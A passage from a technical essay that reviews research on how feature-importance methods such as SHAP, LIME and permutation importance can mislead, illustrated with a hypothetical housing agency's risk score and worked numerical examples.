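The proof needs two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the baseline data must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with straight lines and a few bends elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution and any local behaviour, some model has both, because one can bend the function far from the person until the average gives that attribution. (In the table, the scores at 0 and 4 months are set this way.) Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. Boosted trees move in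 steps, so the condition as written excludes them, although the example would work just as well if P, Q and R were step functions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on neural networks that attribute predictions to groups of features, calls it unsurprising that a linear summary cannot capture a highly non-linear model, and gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The objection has some force, but the counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues are not very complicated either, and Model P has only one bend.

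A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the models people actually train behave this badly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that at *x* = 1, under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagrees with that of the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten small neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables and three image collections. To find the true answer for a test case, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the test case, such as LIME, did much better on some of the tables but failed elsewhere, and nobody could have known in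 advance where they would fail.

A SHAP value near zero is no safer to interpret than a positive one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival comparison. The opposite mistake is possible with Model R, where a feature has a non-zero SHAP value even though small changes to it do not change the score.

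Their remedy is to change the feature and run the model again. They calculate that, for a ten-feature model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive feature more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Answering the caseworker's question about one month of arrears takes only one extra run. That run shows how the score would change, but not whether the household would keep its home.

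### A fact that settles the score and gets zero

SHAP can also credit a prediction to the wrong feature. Suppose an agency gives 1 priority point to any household that already has a support worker. Any other household gets 4 points if it includes children and 0 if it does not. A quarter of households fall into each of the four combinations of having a support worker or not and having children or not, so the average is 1.50 points.

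Take a household with a support worker and no children. It scores 1, which is 0.50 below average. With two features there are two orderings:

| Order of revealing | Support worker | No children |
|---|---|---|
| Support worker first | 1.50 → 1.00, so −0.50 | 1.00 → 1.00, so 0 |
| No children first | 0.50 → 1.00, so +0.50 | 1.50 → 0.50, so −1.00 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | −0.50 |

Every household with a support worker gets 1 point, whether or not it has children. SHAP nevertheless attributes the whole gap to the children feature, which makes no difference to this household's score, and gives the support worker feature a value of zero.

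Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions like this exist even when the output is only yes or no. In their work, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible explanation, which is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the prediction but would not if any fact were removed. For the household above, the only such set consists of the support worker. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists four failures of exactly computed Shapley values: an irrelevant feature with a non-zero value, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one, a relevant feature with a value of zero, and the last two together, as in the example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the misranking result to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

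Whether this refutes SHAP depends on what the reader wanted to know. Households without children average 0.50 points and households with children average 2.50, and the value of −0.50 correctly reflects that difference. The global list is also reasonable. It ranks children (mean absolute value 1.00) ahead of support workers (0.50), and for the half of households without a support worker, children alone determine the score. But the agency would mislead this household by telling it that its score is low because it has no children, since it would also have scored 1 with children.

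The proofs establish that such functions exist, but not how common they are among trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves that question to later research.

### When equally good models disagree

The two problems so far arise within a single model. A third appears when an agency retrains its model. In the example with the duplicate column, a tie-break determined whether living alone (*B*) or its exact copy (*C*) ranked higher in the tree, but the predictions were the same either way.

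Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, turn this into a theorem about three properties of a ranking:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model the training procedure happens to produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

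Suppose that one model gives *B* more importance than *C* and another gives *C* more than *B*. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say *B* above *C*. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful.

The argument is valid and follows almost directly from the definitions, but its premise that good models order two features in opposite ways needs evidence. Caraker and colleagues call this premise the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance of the best one. They derive it from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the pattern of the data unchanged, and the software treats them the same way, then swapping the features inside a model yields an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order.

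Exact copies are symmetric in this sense, but most correlated pairs are not. In their preprint's abstract, Caraker and colleagues assert the impossibility for collinear (strongly correlated) features in general, but their own tests contradict that. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, they found three correlated groups of features, one with a correlation of 0.86, and no unstable pair among them. In artificial credit data, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 and never changed places. Two correlated features change places only if they also matter about equally to the models.

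How much a reversal in the ranking matters depends on the claim. An agency explaining the one model it has deployed doesn't need a ranking that stays the same across models, because a ranking faithful to that model describes it accurately, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a fixed ranking. A researcher who writes that arrears matter more than income for homelessness is making a claim about the data, and cannot defend it with a ranking that another random seed would reverse. Agencies that retrain every year are somewhere in between. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the top reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used, though each reason could still be true of the model it came from.

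The three describe themselves as independent researchers. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and report 305 theorems resting on 16 axioms. The check establishes that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that real software satisfies those axioms. For boosted trees, one group of axioms implies that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one gets 5.26 times as many splits as the other. In the researchers' own runs, the ratio was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. The short argument above uses none of these axioms, and Lean also exposed two contradictions in an earlier set of axioms. But Lean does not check prose, and Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties.

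### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues tested how often rankings flip in practice, using 77 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained 20 boosted-tree models that differed only in their random seed, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). By this test, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%.

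According to the preprint's introduction, the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey did not measure that. The 68% are datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, which can be the two ranked 40th and 41st. Datasets with more features have more pairs that can qualify. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features (12 of 34) and 93% for the rest (40 of 43).

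Caraker and colleagues also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will miss many pairs near the threshold. They give the chance of detecting a pair at the 10% threshold as about 60% in some passages and 32% in others. Their table supports 32%, and gives about 60% for a pair whose order reverses in 15% of models. But chance can also cause datasets to be wrongly counted as unstable. A pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of showing three or more reversals in 20 models. A dataset with twenty such pairs, assuming they are independent, has a 79% chance of counting as unstable. The true share could therefore be above or below 68%.

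The datasets come mostly from a machine-learning benchmark collection, so the figure may not carry over to administrative records, but it does show that flips are common enough for an agency to look for them. When the exercise was repeated on eight datasets with three settings for the trees, the share of unstable datasets stayed between 50% and 75%.

### Averaging many models and reporting ties

Since no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when models disagree, Caraker and colleagues propose to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results. For each pair of features it then computes

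*Z* = |average difference| / (*s*/√*M*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference across models and *M* is the number of models. If *Z* is below 1.96, the list reports a tie.

In artificial data with ten features, the order of two correlated features differed between repeated runs 16% to 19% of the time with single models and 3% to 4% of the time with averages of 25. On a German credit dataset, the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone swapped places in 40% of single models and in none of the averages. Averaging helped less with other pairs, such as the perimeter and area of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset, which swapped 48% of the time with single models and 29.8% of the time with averages of 25. This conflicts with the preprint's summary, which gives a rate below 1% for averages of 25 or more models.

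The number of models needed grows quickly as two features get closer in importance. By the paper's calculation, keeping the chance of a reversal at 5% takes about 2.71 × (*s*/Δ)² models, where Δ is the true difference in average importance. If Δ is a tenth of *s*, that comes to 271 models. A tie in a list based on 25 models can therefore mean either that two features matter equally or that 25 models were too few to separate them.

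Averaging also cannot reveal a bias that every model shares. If the housing agency's software always breaks ties in favour of the first column, it will credit *B* and never *C*, however many times the agency retrains. Similarly, when Caraker and colleagues switched off random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 of their boosted-tree models gave the same ranking.

The averaged list describes how much the models produced by a training procedure typically rely on each feature. This makes it better evidence for a researcher than a single model's list, though it still does not measure predictive information or causal effect. Its main limitation for policy work is that it does not describe the one model the agency uses to score households. If that model relies on *B* and ignores *C*, a list that ranks them equally misstates how the agency computed a claimant's score. Caraker and colleagues advise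 people who need to explain or debug a particular deployed model to report that model's own values with a warning about instability.

### Columns with many categories

Impurity importance, the gain score from decision trees, has a bias that is visible with only four households. Two lost their homes and two did not, so the group's Gini impurity is 0.50. The table has three columns of pure noise. The first is a yes-or-no flag that is "yes" for two households. The second is a reference number, which the software can split at any cut-off. The third is a code with a different label for each household, and the software can divide the labels into two groups in any way.

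The flag separates the two outcomes perfectly in a third of cases and otherwise gains nothing, so its average gain is 0.17. With the reference number, the software can always cut off one household at the end of the list for a gain of at least 0.17, and in a third of cases it finds a perfect cut, so the average gain is 0.28. With the labels, it can always put the two households that lost their homes on one side, for a gain of 0.50. The three columns are equally worthless, but the highest score is three times the lowest. A forest of deep trees makes many splits in groups nearly this small, so the undeserved gains add up.

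In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed that random forest importance is unreliable when features differ in their scale of measurement or number of categories, though they consider it a sensible way to select variables in many applications. They were concerned with genetics, but administrative data also mix yes-or-no flags with ages, postcodes and office codes, so a postcode can outrank a flag partly because it offers more places to split.

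*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes a corrected version of impurity importance that is not biased by the number of categories a feature has and is almost as fast to compute as the standard version. It works for forests that predict categories, numbers or survival times. An agency whose software lacks it can at least add a column of random numbers to the table, retrain the model, and distrust any real feature that ranks below the random one.

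### Shuffling and impossible people

Permutation importance has a different weakness, which is that it overrates correlated features. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this happens because shuffling makes the model extrapolate, or predict for cases unlike any in the training data. In their example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the measure then depends partly on what the model predicts for them.

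They tested this with an outcome whose recipe they knew. It was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise:

| Feature | *x*₁ to *x*₅ | *x*₆ | *x*₇ | *x*₈ | *x*₉ | *x*₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.0 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

All the features had the same range, so the weights give the correct order of importance. In each of 50 simulations, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 cases and fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three models. Then they gave *x*₁ and *x*₂ a correlation of 0.9 without changing the weights. The forests and the neural networks ranked *x*₁ and *x*₂ above *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, which have the same weight, and often above *x*₉, which has a larger one. The ranking from linear regression did not change. Larger samples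 removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but reduced it only gradually when the correlation was strong.

Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of a feature depends only on its coefficient and its own variance, whatever its correlation with other features. A linear model follows the same straight line where there are no data, but forests and neural networks don't necessarily do so.

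In a smaller simulation, a forest was trained on data in which the outcome depended on *x*₁ alone, but *x*₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁. Hardly any training case combined a high *x*₁ with a low *x*₂. For such a case, some trees in the forest predicted the average for cases with a similar *x*₁, and others predicted the average for cases with a similar *x*₂. Shuffling *x*₂ therefore changed the forest's predictions and gave importance to a feature with no influence on the outcome. Neural networks trained on data of this kind went wrong in another way. The predictions of a hundred networks were similar where there were training cases and diverged where there were none.

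The inflated scores are correct in a narrow sense, because they reflect the forest's actual predictions for impossible cases, such as a pregnant man. But a public agency will never apply the model to such a case, so this kind of reliance affects nobody.

Hooker and Mentch compare four replacements:

- draw new values of the feature that fit the person's other features;
- drop the feature and retrain;
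- shuffle the feature and retrain;
- draw new values that fit the other features, and retrain.

In the ten-feature simulation, all four methods gave the same order, apart from random variation. Each requires either training another model or modeling how the features depend on one another. They also measure a different kind of importance, under which *x*₁ and *x*₂ become less important as their correlation rises, because each can substitute for the other, as the duplicate columns did under drop-column importance.

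The choice of importance measure made a difference in real data on hourly bicycle rentals, with 14 features. Temperature looked important under the random forest software's default shuffling measure, but quite unimportant when Hooker and Mentch retrained the model after shuffling. Someone choosing features from the default ranking might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

Part of the bias may arise before the shuffling. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) attribute the bias to two mechanisms: trees tend to select correlated features as they grow, and unrestricted shuffling gives those features a further advantage. They proposed conditional permutation to correct it. Specialists have disagreed about the first mechanism. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*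 contrasts this finding with a study by Nicodemus and Malley, who reported that random forests select uncorrelated features more often across all their splits unless the effects are large.

There is more agreement about unrestricted shuffling. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call measures that use it flawed because of extrapolation. Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 paper by Fisher and colleagues on permutation importance. The 2026 team proposes three replacements and reports that they reduce or eliminate extrapolation. The first is a conditional version of model reliance. The second uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of a feature that keep its relationship to the other features but carry no extra information about the outcome. The third restricts the design of accumulated local effects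 plots, which move each case only a short distance at a time.

### Four methods and fifty features

In June 2026 Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank of England's model review staff, published a broader test, *Explainability in machine learning*, on the Bank's staff blog. Posts there give their writers' views, not necessarily the Bank's. They generated tables of 50,000 rows and 50 features, some with independent features and some with correlated ones. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance to each. They compared the resulting rankings with the true weights, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and negative for largely reversed ones, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

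Every method's agreement with the true ranking was close to 1 when features were independent. Median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when features were correlated, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the true top three features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that explanations deteriorate sharply even under mild correlation. The median correlation in their data was only about 0.20, but a smaller number of pairs were more strongly correlated and could account for much of the deterioration. They also score each ranking against the weights that generated the data, so a ranking scores poorly if the method misdescribes the model or if the model has learned a different rule from the true one. In the second case the explanation would not be at fault, but the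 low score would still matter to anyone who reads the ranking as a finding about the world, because on real data nobody could tell which of the two errors had occurred.

They recommend that analysts map the correlations, group related features under headings such as credit behaviour or demographics, and report importance for each group. The housing agency would then report one figure for arrears, whether recorded in months or in pounds, and one for living alone, whichever register it came from. They warn that choosing the groups can become a research task in its own right when many features are correlated.

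## Experiments that apply several measures to one model

With real data, nobody can check a ranking against the true weights, but anyone can compute two rankings of the same model and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of conflicting explanations in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Neely and colleagues had already found, in a 2021 workshop paper, that several methods rank features differently. Krishna and colleagues added a definition of disagreement based on interviews with data scientists, a larger experiment, and a survey on what people do when two explanations conflict. They studied local attributions rather than global rankings.

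### What counts as disagreement

The 25 data scientists interviewed worked for American technology and finance companies and regularly used methods such as SHAP and LIME. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the scores themselves could not be compared, because LIME's are the coefficients of a small model and SHAP's are shares of a prediction. Instead, they compared which features appeared in the top five to ten, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

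Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. To see how they work, suppose two methods explain one household's risk score, and each lists its four largest features with a sign for the direction:

- Method 1: arrears (+), address changes (+), income (−), age (+)
- Method 2: arrears (+), address changes (−), age (+), household size (+)

| Measure | What it reports | These two lists | Random lists, top 5 of 7 |
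|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-k agreement) | Share of the top *k* features that appear in both lists | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists in the same place | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists in the same place with the same sign | 0.25 | 0.07 |
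| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs, among features the user picks, that have the same order in both lists | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders of the features the user picks | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two rows assume the user has picked arrears, address changes and age. The same two lists agree perfectly by one measure and hardly at all by another. The right-hand column gives the average for two lists of seven features in random order with random signs, when *k* is 5. In that setting, a feature agreement of 0.71 is no better than chance.

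### Six methods on the same predictions

Krishna and colleagues used two tables of data, one on defendants and one on German loan applicants, along with collections of news sentences and photographs. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each table. They used a recurrent neural network for the sentences and an existing image network for the photographs.

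The researchers explained the predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output as each feature changes. The plain gradient method reports that slope. SmoothGrad averages the slope over nearby points. Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the person's value for the feature. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline case to the person's case, then multiplies by the difference between the person's value and the baseline value. A tree model's output changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient, and the researchers could use only LIME and Kernel SHAP on tree models.

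The defendant dataset comes from COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American judges use, and covers 4,937 people with seven features each. The models predicted whether COMPAS had rated a person high or low risk, not whether the person went on to reoffend. Reoffending within two years was one of the seven inputs, although a court could not know this when it needed the score. The results are therefore evidence about explanation methods, not about how COMPAS works.

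For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to put features in opposite orders. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were slightly higher than the other measures, but they would also be the highest if the rankings were random. For example, two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. Rank agreement fell as the lists got longer. Random rankings would give a rank agreement of one in seven at any length, so the fall suggests that the methods agreed more about the first places than about the later ones.

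Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This can happen without any error, because the gradient describes how the score would respond to a change, while Gradient × Input divides up a household's existing score. Under the housing agency's rule, 6*A* + 2*B*, every household has a gradient of 6 for a past overpayment (*A*) and 2 for living alone (*B*). For someone who lives alone and has no past overpayment, Gradient × Input gives 6 × 0 = 0 for the overpayment and 2 × 1 = 2 for living alone, which reverses the order.

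Krishna and colleagues suggest that model complexity is another cause of disagreement, because a complex model is harder to approximate and different methods may produce different false explanations of it. Disagreement about the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement about the logistic regression. But methods also disagreed about the logistic regression, whose formula anyone can read, so complexity can't be the whole cause. Both models were 84% accurate on COMPAS.

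Agreement on rank was lower in the German credit data, which has 20 features. Part of the drop comes from the number of features, because two random lists have a one in 20 chance of having the same feature in a given place, compared with one in seven when there are seven features. Krishna and colleagues similarly note that more features can be ordered in more ways. For the news sentences, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

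### How data scientists chose between explanations

The survey had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network, showing all seven features, and rated how much the explanations in each pair agreed. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed and that 4% completely agreed. According to the paper's appendix, the survey showed each pair of methods applied to the defendant for whom their rankings were most alike. Explanations for a typical defendant would probably have disagreed more.

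Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Otherwise they had clear favourites. They chose Kernel SHAP two-thirds of the time and Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. They gave three main kinds of reason:

- One method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
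- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23%).

None of these reasons shows whether the explanation is right about this model. Relying on intuition is especially risky for a public agency, because people who keep the explanation they expected will not find out that the model has learned a strange pattern. One of the interviewed data scientists described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted towards approval. The interviewee would trust the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second. If the second was accurate, choosing the first would hide a fault in the model.

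A survey participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. An auditor who runs a different method may therefore not see such a warning.

Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven settled these with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to settle them, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. Krishna and colleagues say that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no method, but that is 12 of 14 people, too few to show how common this is. The participants also built or studied models, whereas a caseworker might see only the explanation that such a person had selected.

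### The same measure, run twice

SHAP can also rank the same model's features differently from one run to the next, because general-purpose software often samples the subsets of features, the background rows that fill in for absent features, or both.

Suppose the housing agency changes its score to 6*A* + 2*B* + *D*, where *D* is 1 if the household rents privately, as 40% of households do. For a household that has no past overpayment and does not rent privately, the exact marginal SHAP values are −6 × 0.05 = −0.30 for *A* and −0.40 for *D*, so *D* ranks higher. But if the software uses 100 randomly chosen households as its background, and seven of them have a past overpayment instead of the expected five while 40 rent privately, the value for *A* becomes −0.42 and *A* ranks higher. If past overpayment and private renting are independent, the order reverses in about 22% of random samples of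 100 households.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with real data in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They used 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's own tutorials, and explained each person's prediction five times, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. In one of their datasets, Give Me Some Credit, the models use ten features to predict serious late payment, and the test set has 9,000 borrowers. Essentially none of the pairs exceeded the randomized baseline when judged by the distance between the two sets of scores, but between 10% and 65% did when judged by which features were in the top three, depending on the model and on how the software chose its background rows.

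The baseline for the top three describes how much two noisy copies of the same ranking would differ. Hwang and colleagues start from a fixed order of the features and generate random copies of it with the Mallows model, in which each pair of features out of order multiplies the probability of a copy by *q*. They try *q* = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, generating 20,000 pairs of copies each time. For each pair they compute the Jaccard distance between the two top threes:

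distance = 1 − (features in both top threes) / (features in either)

The threshold is the lowest of the three average distances, about 0.30. Replacing just one of the top three features gives a distance of 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, so any change in the top three exceeds the threshold. The 10% to 65% is therefore the share of comparisons in which at least one of the three features changed.

By the Mallows formula, two copies generated with *q* = 0.3 have different top threes about 57% of the time. Most of the 10% to 65% range lies below that rate, so it does not show that SHAP is noisier than the random copies. The baseline for distances is no more informative. It divides a fixed total of 0.4 randomly among the features, which gives a threshold of about 0.125 for ten features. On this dataset, explanations from 100 random rows differed from explanations based on all the training data by only 0.006 to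 0.010 on average, so almost nothing could have exceeded that threshold. Hwang and colleagues describe the baselines as reference scales, not tests of significance or practical harm.

For one type of neural network, with random background rows, two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. For 67.7% of borrowers, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. A lender that took its main reason for a refusal from one run would often have given a different reason if it had used another. On the German credit data, the figures were only 4.4% and 8.1%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data.

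Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. The model gave one German loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet two runs ranked completely different features in the top three. Hwang and colleagues open with this extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Larger background samples make the rankings more stable. For the same type of neural network on Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 background rows instead of 100 cut the share of comparisons in which the top three features changed from 49% to 19%. On a small diabetes dataset, the changes essentially disappeared when the software used all the training rows. But computing time can be a serious constraint, since one run over the 9,000 borrowers with 100 rows took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. An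 agency could instead fix the random seed, the number that determines which rows the software draws, so that everyone gets the same list each time. However, that list would be no more accurate than the list from any other run.

Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose estimators for every model so that all the explanations came from the same procedure. Tree models have faster algorithms that don't sample the subsets, so an agency that uses trees can remove much of this noise.

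### Attaching confidence to a rank

Researchers can also report how many places in a ranking are reliable. *Provably Stable Rankings with SHAP and LIME* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents a way to do this for individual predictions. The procedure tests whether the first feature's SHAP value is reliably larger than the second's, then compares the second with the third in the same way, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. If each test uses an error rate of α/2, with α chosen in advance, the chance that any verified place is wrong is at most α, provided the software has drawn enough samples. In the paper's trials on five datasets, the actual error rates stayed below the chosen ones.

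For 250 German loan applicants, the procedure verified a median of one place in the feature ranking, or two when Goldwasser and Hooker allowed a 20% chance of error. It verified at most five places for any applicant, and none or one for many. A chart of the top ten features would have shown far more places than the procedure could verify.

More sampling can verify further places, but close features are expensive to separate. The number of samples needed for each of two neighbouring features is roughly

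*n* = (*t*/Δ)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where Δ is the gap between their SHAP values, σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the sampled contributions vary, and *t* is the cut-off for the test. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples. Goldwasser and Hooker's RankSHAP algorithm saves effort by drawing extra samples only for high-ranking features whose order is still in doubt. They also distinguish between finding the true order and getting the same order again. An agency that wants a second run to reproduce its list needs about twice as many samples, because the second run has noise of its own.

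Global lists average over many people, which cancels out much of the noise in individual explanations, but they still depend on which people are in the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, illustrate this with exact SHAP values for a model of bicycle rentals. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations each. In 69.4% of the samples, the working-day feature ranked above the month feature, with the other features in their usual places. In 29.1%, those two were swapped.

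Neuhof and Benjamini propose giving each feature a range of ranks instead of a single rank. They compare every pair of features, correcting for the number of comparisons. Suppose there are seven features, and temperature is reliably more important than four of the others and reliably less important than one. Its rank must then be second or third. If the agency chooses 90% confidence, all the ranges should be correct at once at least 90% of the time. In simulations they were all correct almost 100% of the time, so the ranges are wider than they need to be. Neuhof and Benjamini warn, however, that a few extremely large values can undermine the guarantee. The housing agency could use this method to report that arrears rank 1st and address changes rank 2nd to 4th, and so avoid claiming an order that its sample does not support.

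These ranges cover only sampling error. Neuhof and Benjamini define a feature's true rank as the rank a given method would assign it in a given model with unlimited data, and they leave differences between methods to future research. For the agency's original score, permutation importance with squared error ranks past overpayments first, while marginal SHAP ranks living alone first. With enough data, each method's ranking would be nearly certain, but the two rankings would still differ.

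### When measures agree

Some methods agree closely. When Krishna and colleagues treated whole regions of a photograph as features, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. In the Bank of England staff's simulations, all four methods came close to the true ranking when features were independent. Agreement between methods rules out some kinds of error, such as a faulty calculation in one of the programs.

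Methods can agree because they work in similar ways. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a simple model to the original model's outputs for artificial cases. If the original model behaves oddly on those cases, both explanations can be wrong in the same way. Permutation importance and marginal SHAP also share a weakness, because both depend on predictions for combinations of feature values that no real person could have.

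Repeated runs can also give consistent results that are far from the intended one. Hwang and colleagues tested a shortcut that replaces the background data with 100 representative points found by K-Means clustering. The runs barely differed, but for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these explanations had a different top three from the explanation computed with all the training data, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. They point out that the shortcut may be estimating a different quantity instead of making an error. Either way, an agency that judged methods only by their consistency would have chosen the one furthest from the full-data result.

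Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses. Shuffling a column can create impossible households, which can inflate its permutation score. A drop-column score can shrink to zero when another column holds nearly the same information. If both measures rank arrears first in a model that predicts homelessness, neither problem is likely to explain the result. But both measures use the same table, so if job loss is the main cause of homelessness and the table omits it, both can still rank arrears first.

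## Experiments that compare equally accurate models

An AutoML search usually finds several models that predict about equally well, but the software explains only one of them. If the top ten models on the housing agency's leaderboard score within half a percentage point, the agency publishes the importance list of the highest-scoring one. Another of the ten might have produced a different ranking of the features, and an analyst who can see all ten lists can pick the most convenient one.

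### Which models count as equally good

The Rashomon set takes its name from a film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Formally, it is

*R*(ε) = {*f* ∈ *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + ε}

where *F* is the class of models under consideration, *L* is the average loss, *f*₀ is the best model in the class, and ε is the tolerance.

The analyst chooses *F*, *L* and ε, and each choice changes the set. In H2O's documentation example, the best model had an AUC of 0.790. A tolerance of 1% of that score admits models with AUCs down to 0.782, while a 15% tolerance admits models down to 0.67, which few agencies would accept as equally good.

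Similarly accurate models can differ in their predictions for individual people as well as in their feature rankings. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* reports an experiment on COMPAS data about defendants, in which a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from it for over 17% of defendants. The choice among all the competing models affected the predictions for 44%. Two good models may therefore have different importance lists partly because they classify different people as high risk.

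### The range of importance across good models

The journal version of the paper that generalised permutation importance, by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), proposes reporting a range instead of a single score. Model class reliance consists of the lowest and highest permutation importance that a feature takes among the models in a Rashomon set:

MCR₋(ε) = min MR(*f*) and MCR₊(ε) = max MR(*f*), over all *f* in *R*(ε)

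where MR(*f*) is how much model *f* relies on the feature.

The housing agency's rule, 6*A* + 2*B*, is an example. As before, *A* is a past overpayment, *B* is living alone, and *C* is an exact copy of *B* that the rule does not use. The class contains every score of the form constant + *aA* + *bB* + *cC* in which *b* and *c* are not negative, and a model counts as good if its mean squared error is at most 0.05, about 2% of the outcome's variance.

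The weight *a* on *A* can then range from 4.97 to 7.03. The permutation importance of *A* is 0.57*a*, so it ranges from 2.84 to 4.00. The permutation importance of *B* is 0.5*b*(2 − *c*), which is 0 for a model that uses only *C*.

| Feature | Agency's own rule | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past overpayment (*A*) | 3.42 | 2.84 | 4.00 |
| Lives alone (*B*) | 2.00 | about 0 | 2.45 |
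| Copy of *B* (*C*) | 0 | about 0 | 2.45 |
| *B* and *C*, shuffled together | 2.00 | 1.55 | 2.45 |

Every good model in this class relies more on past overpayments than on either column about living alone, because the lowest score for *A* is above the highest for *B* and *C*. A model can be good without using *B* or without using *C*, but the last row shows that every good model uses at least one of them.

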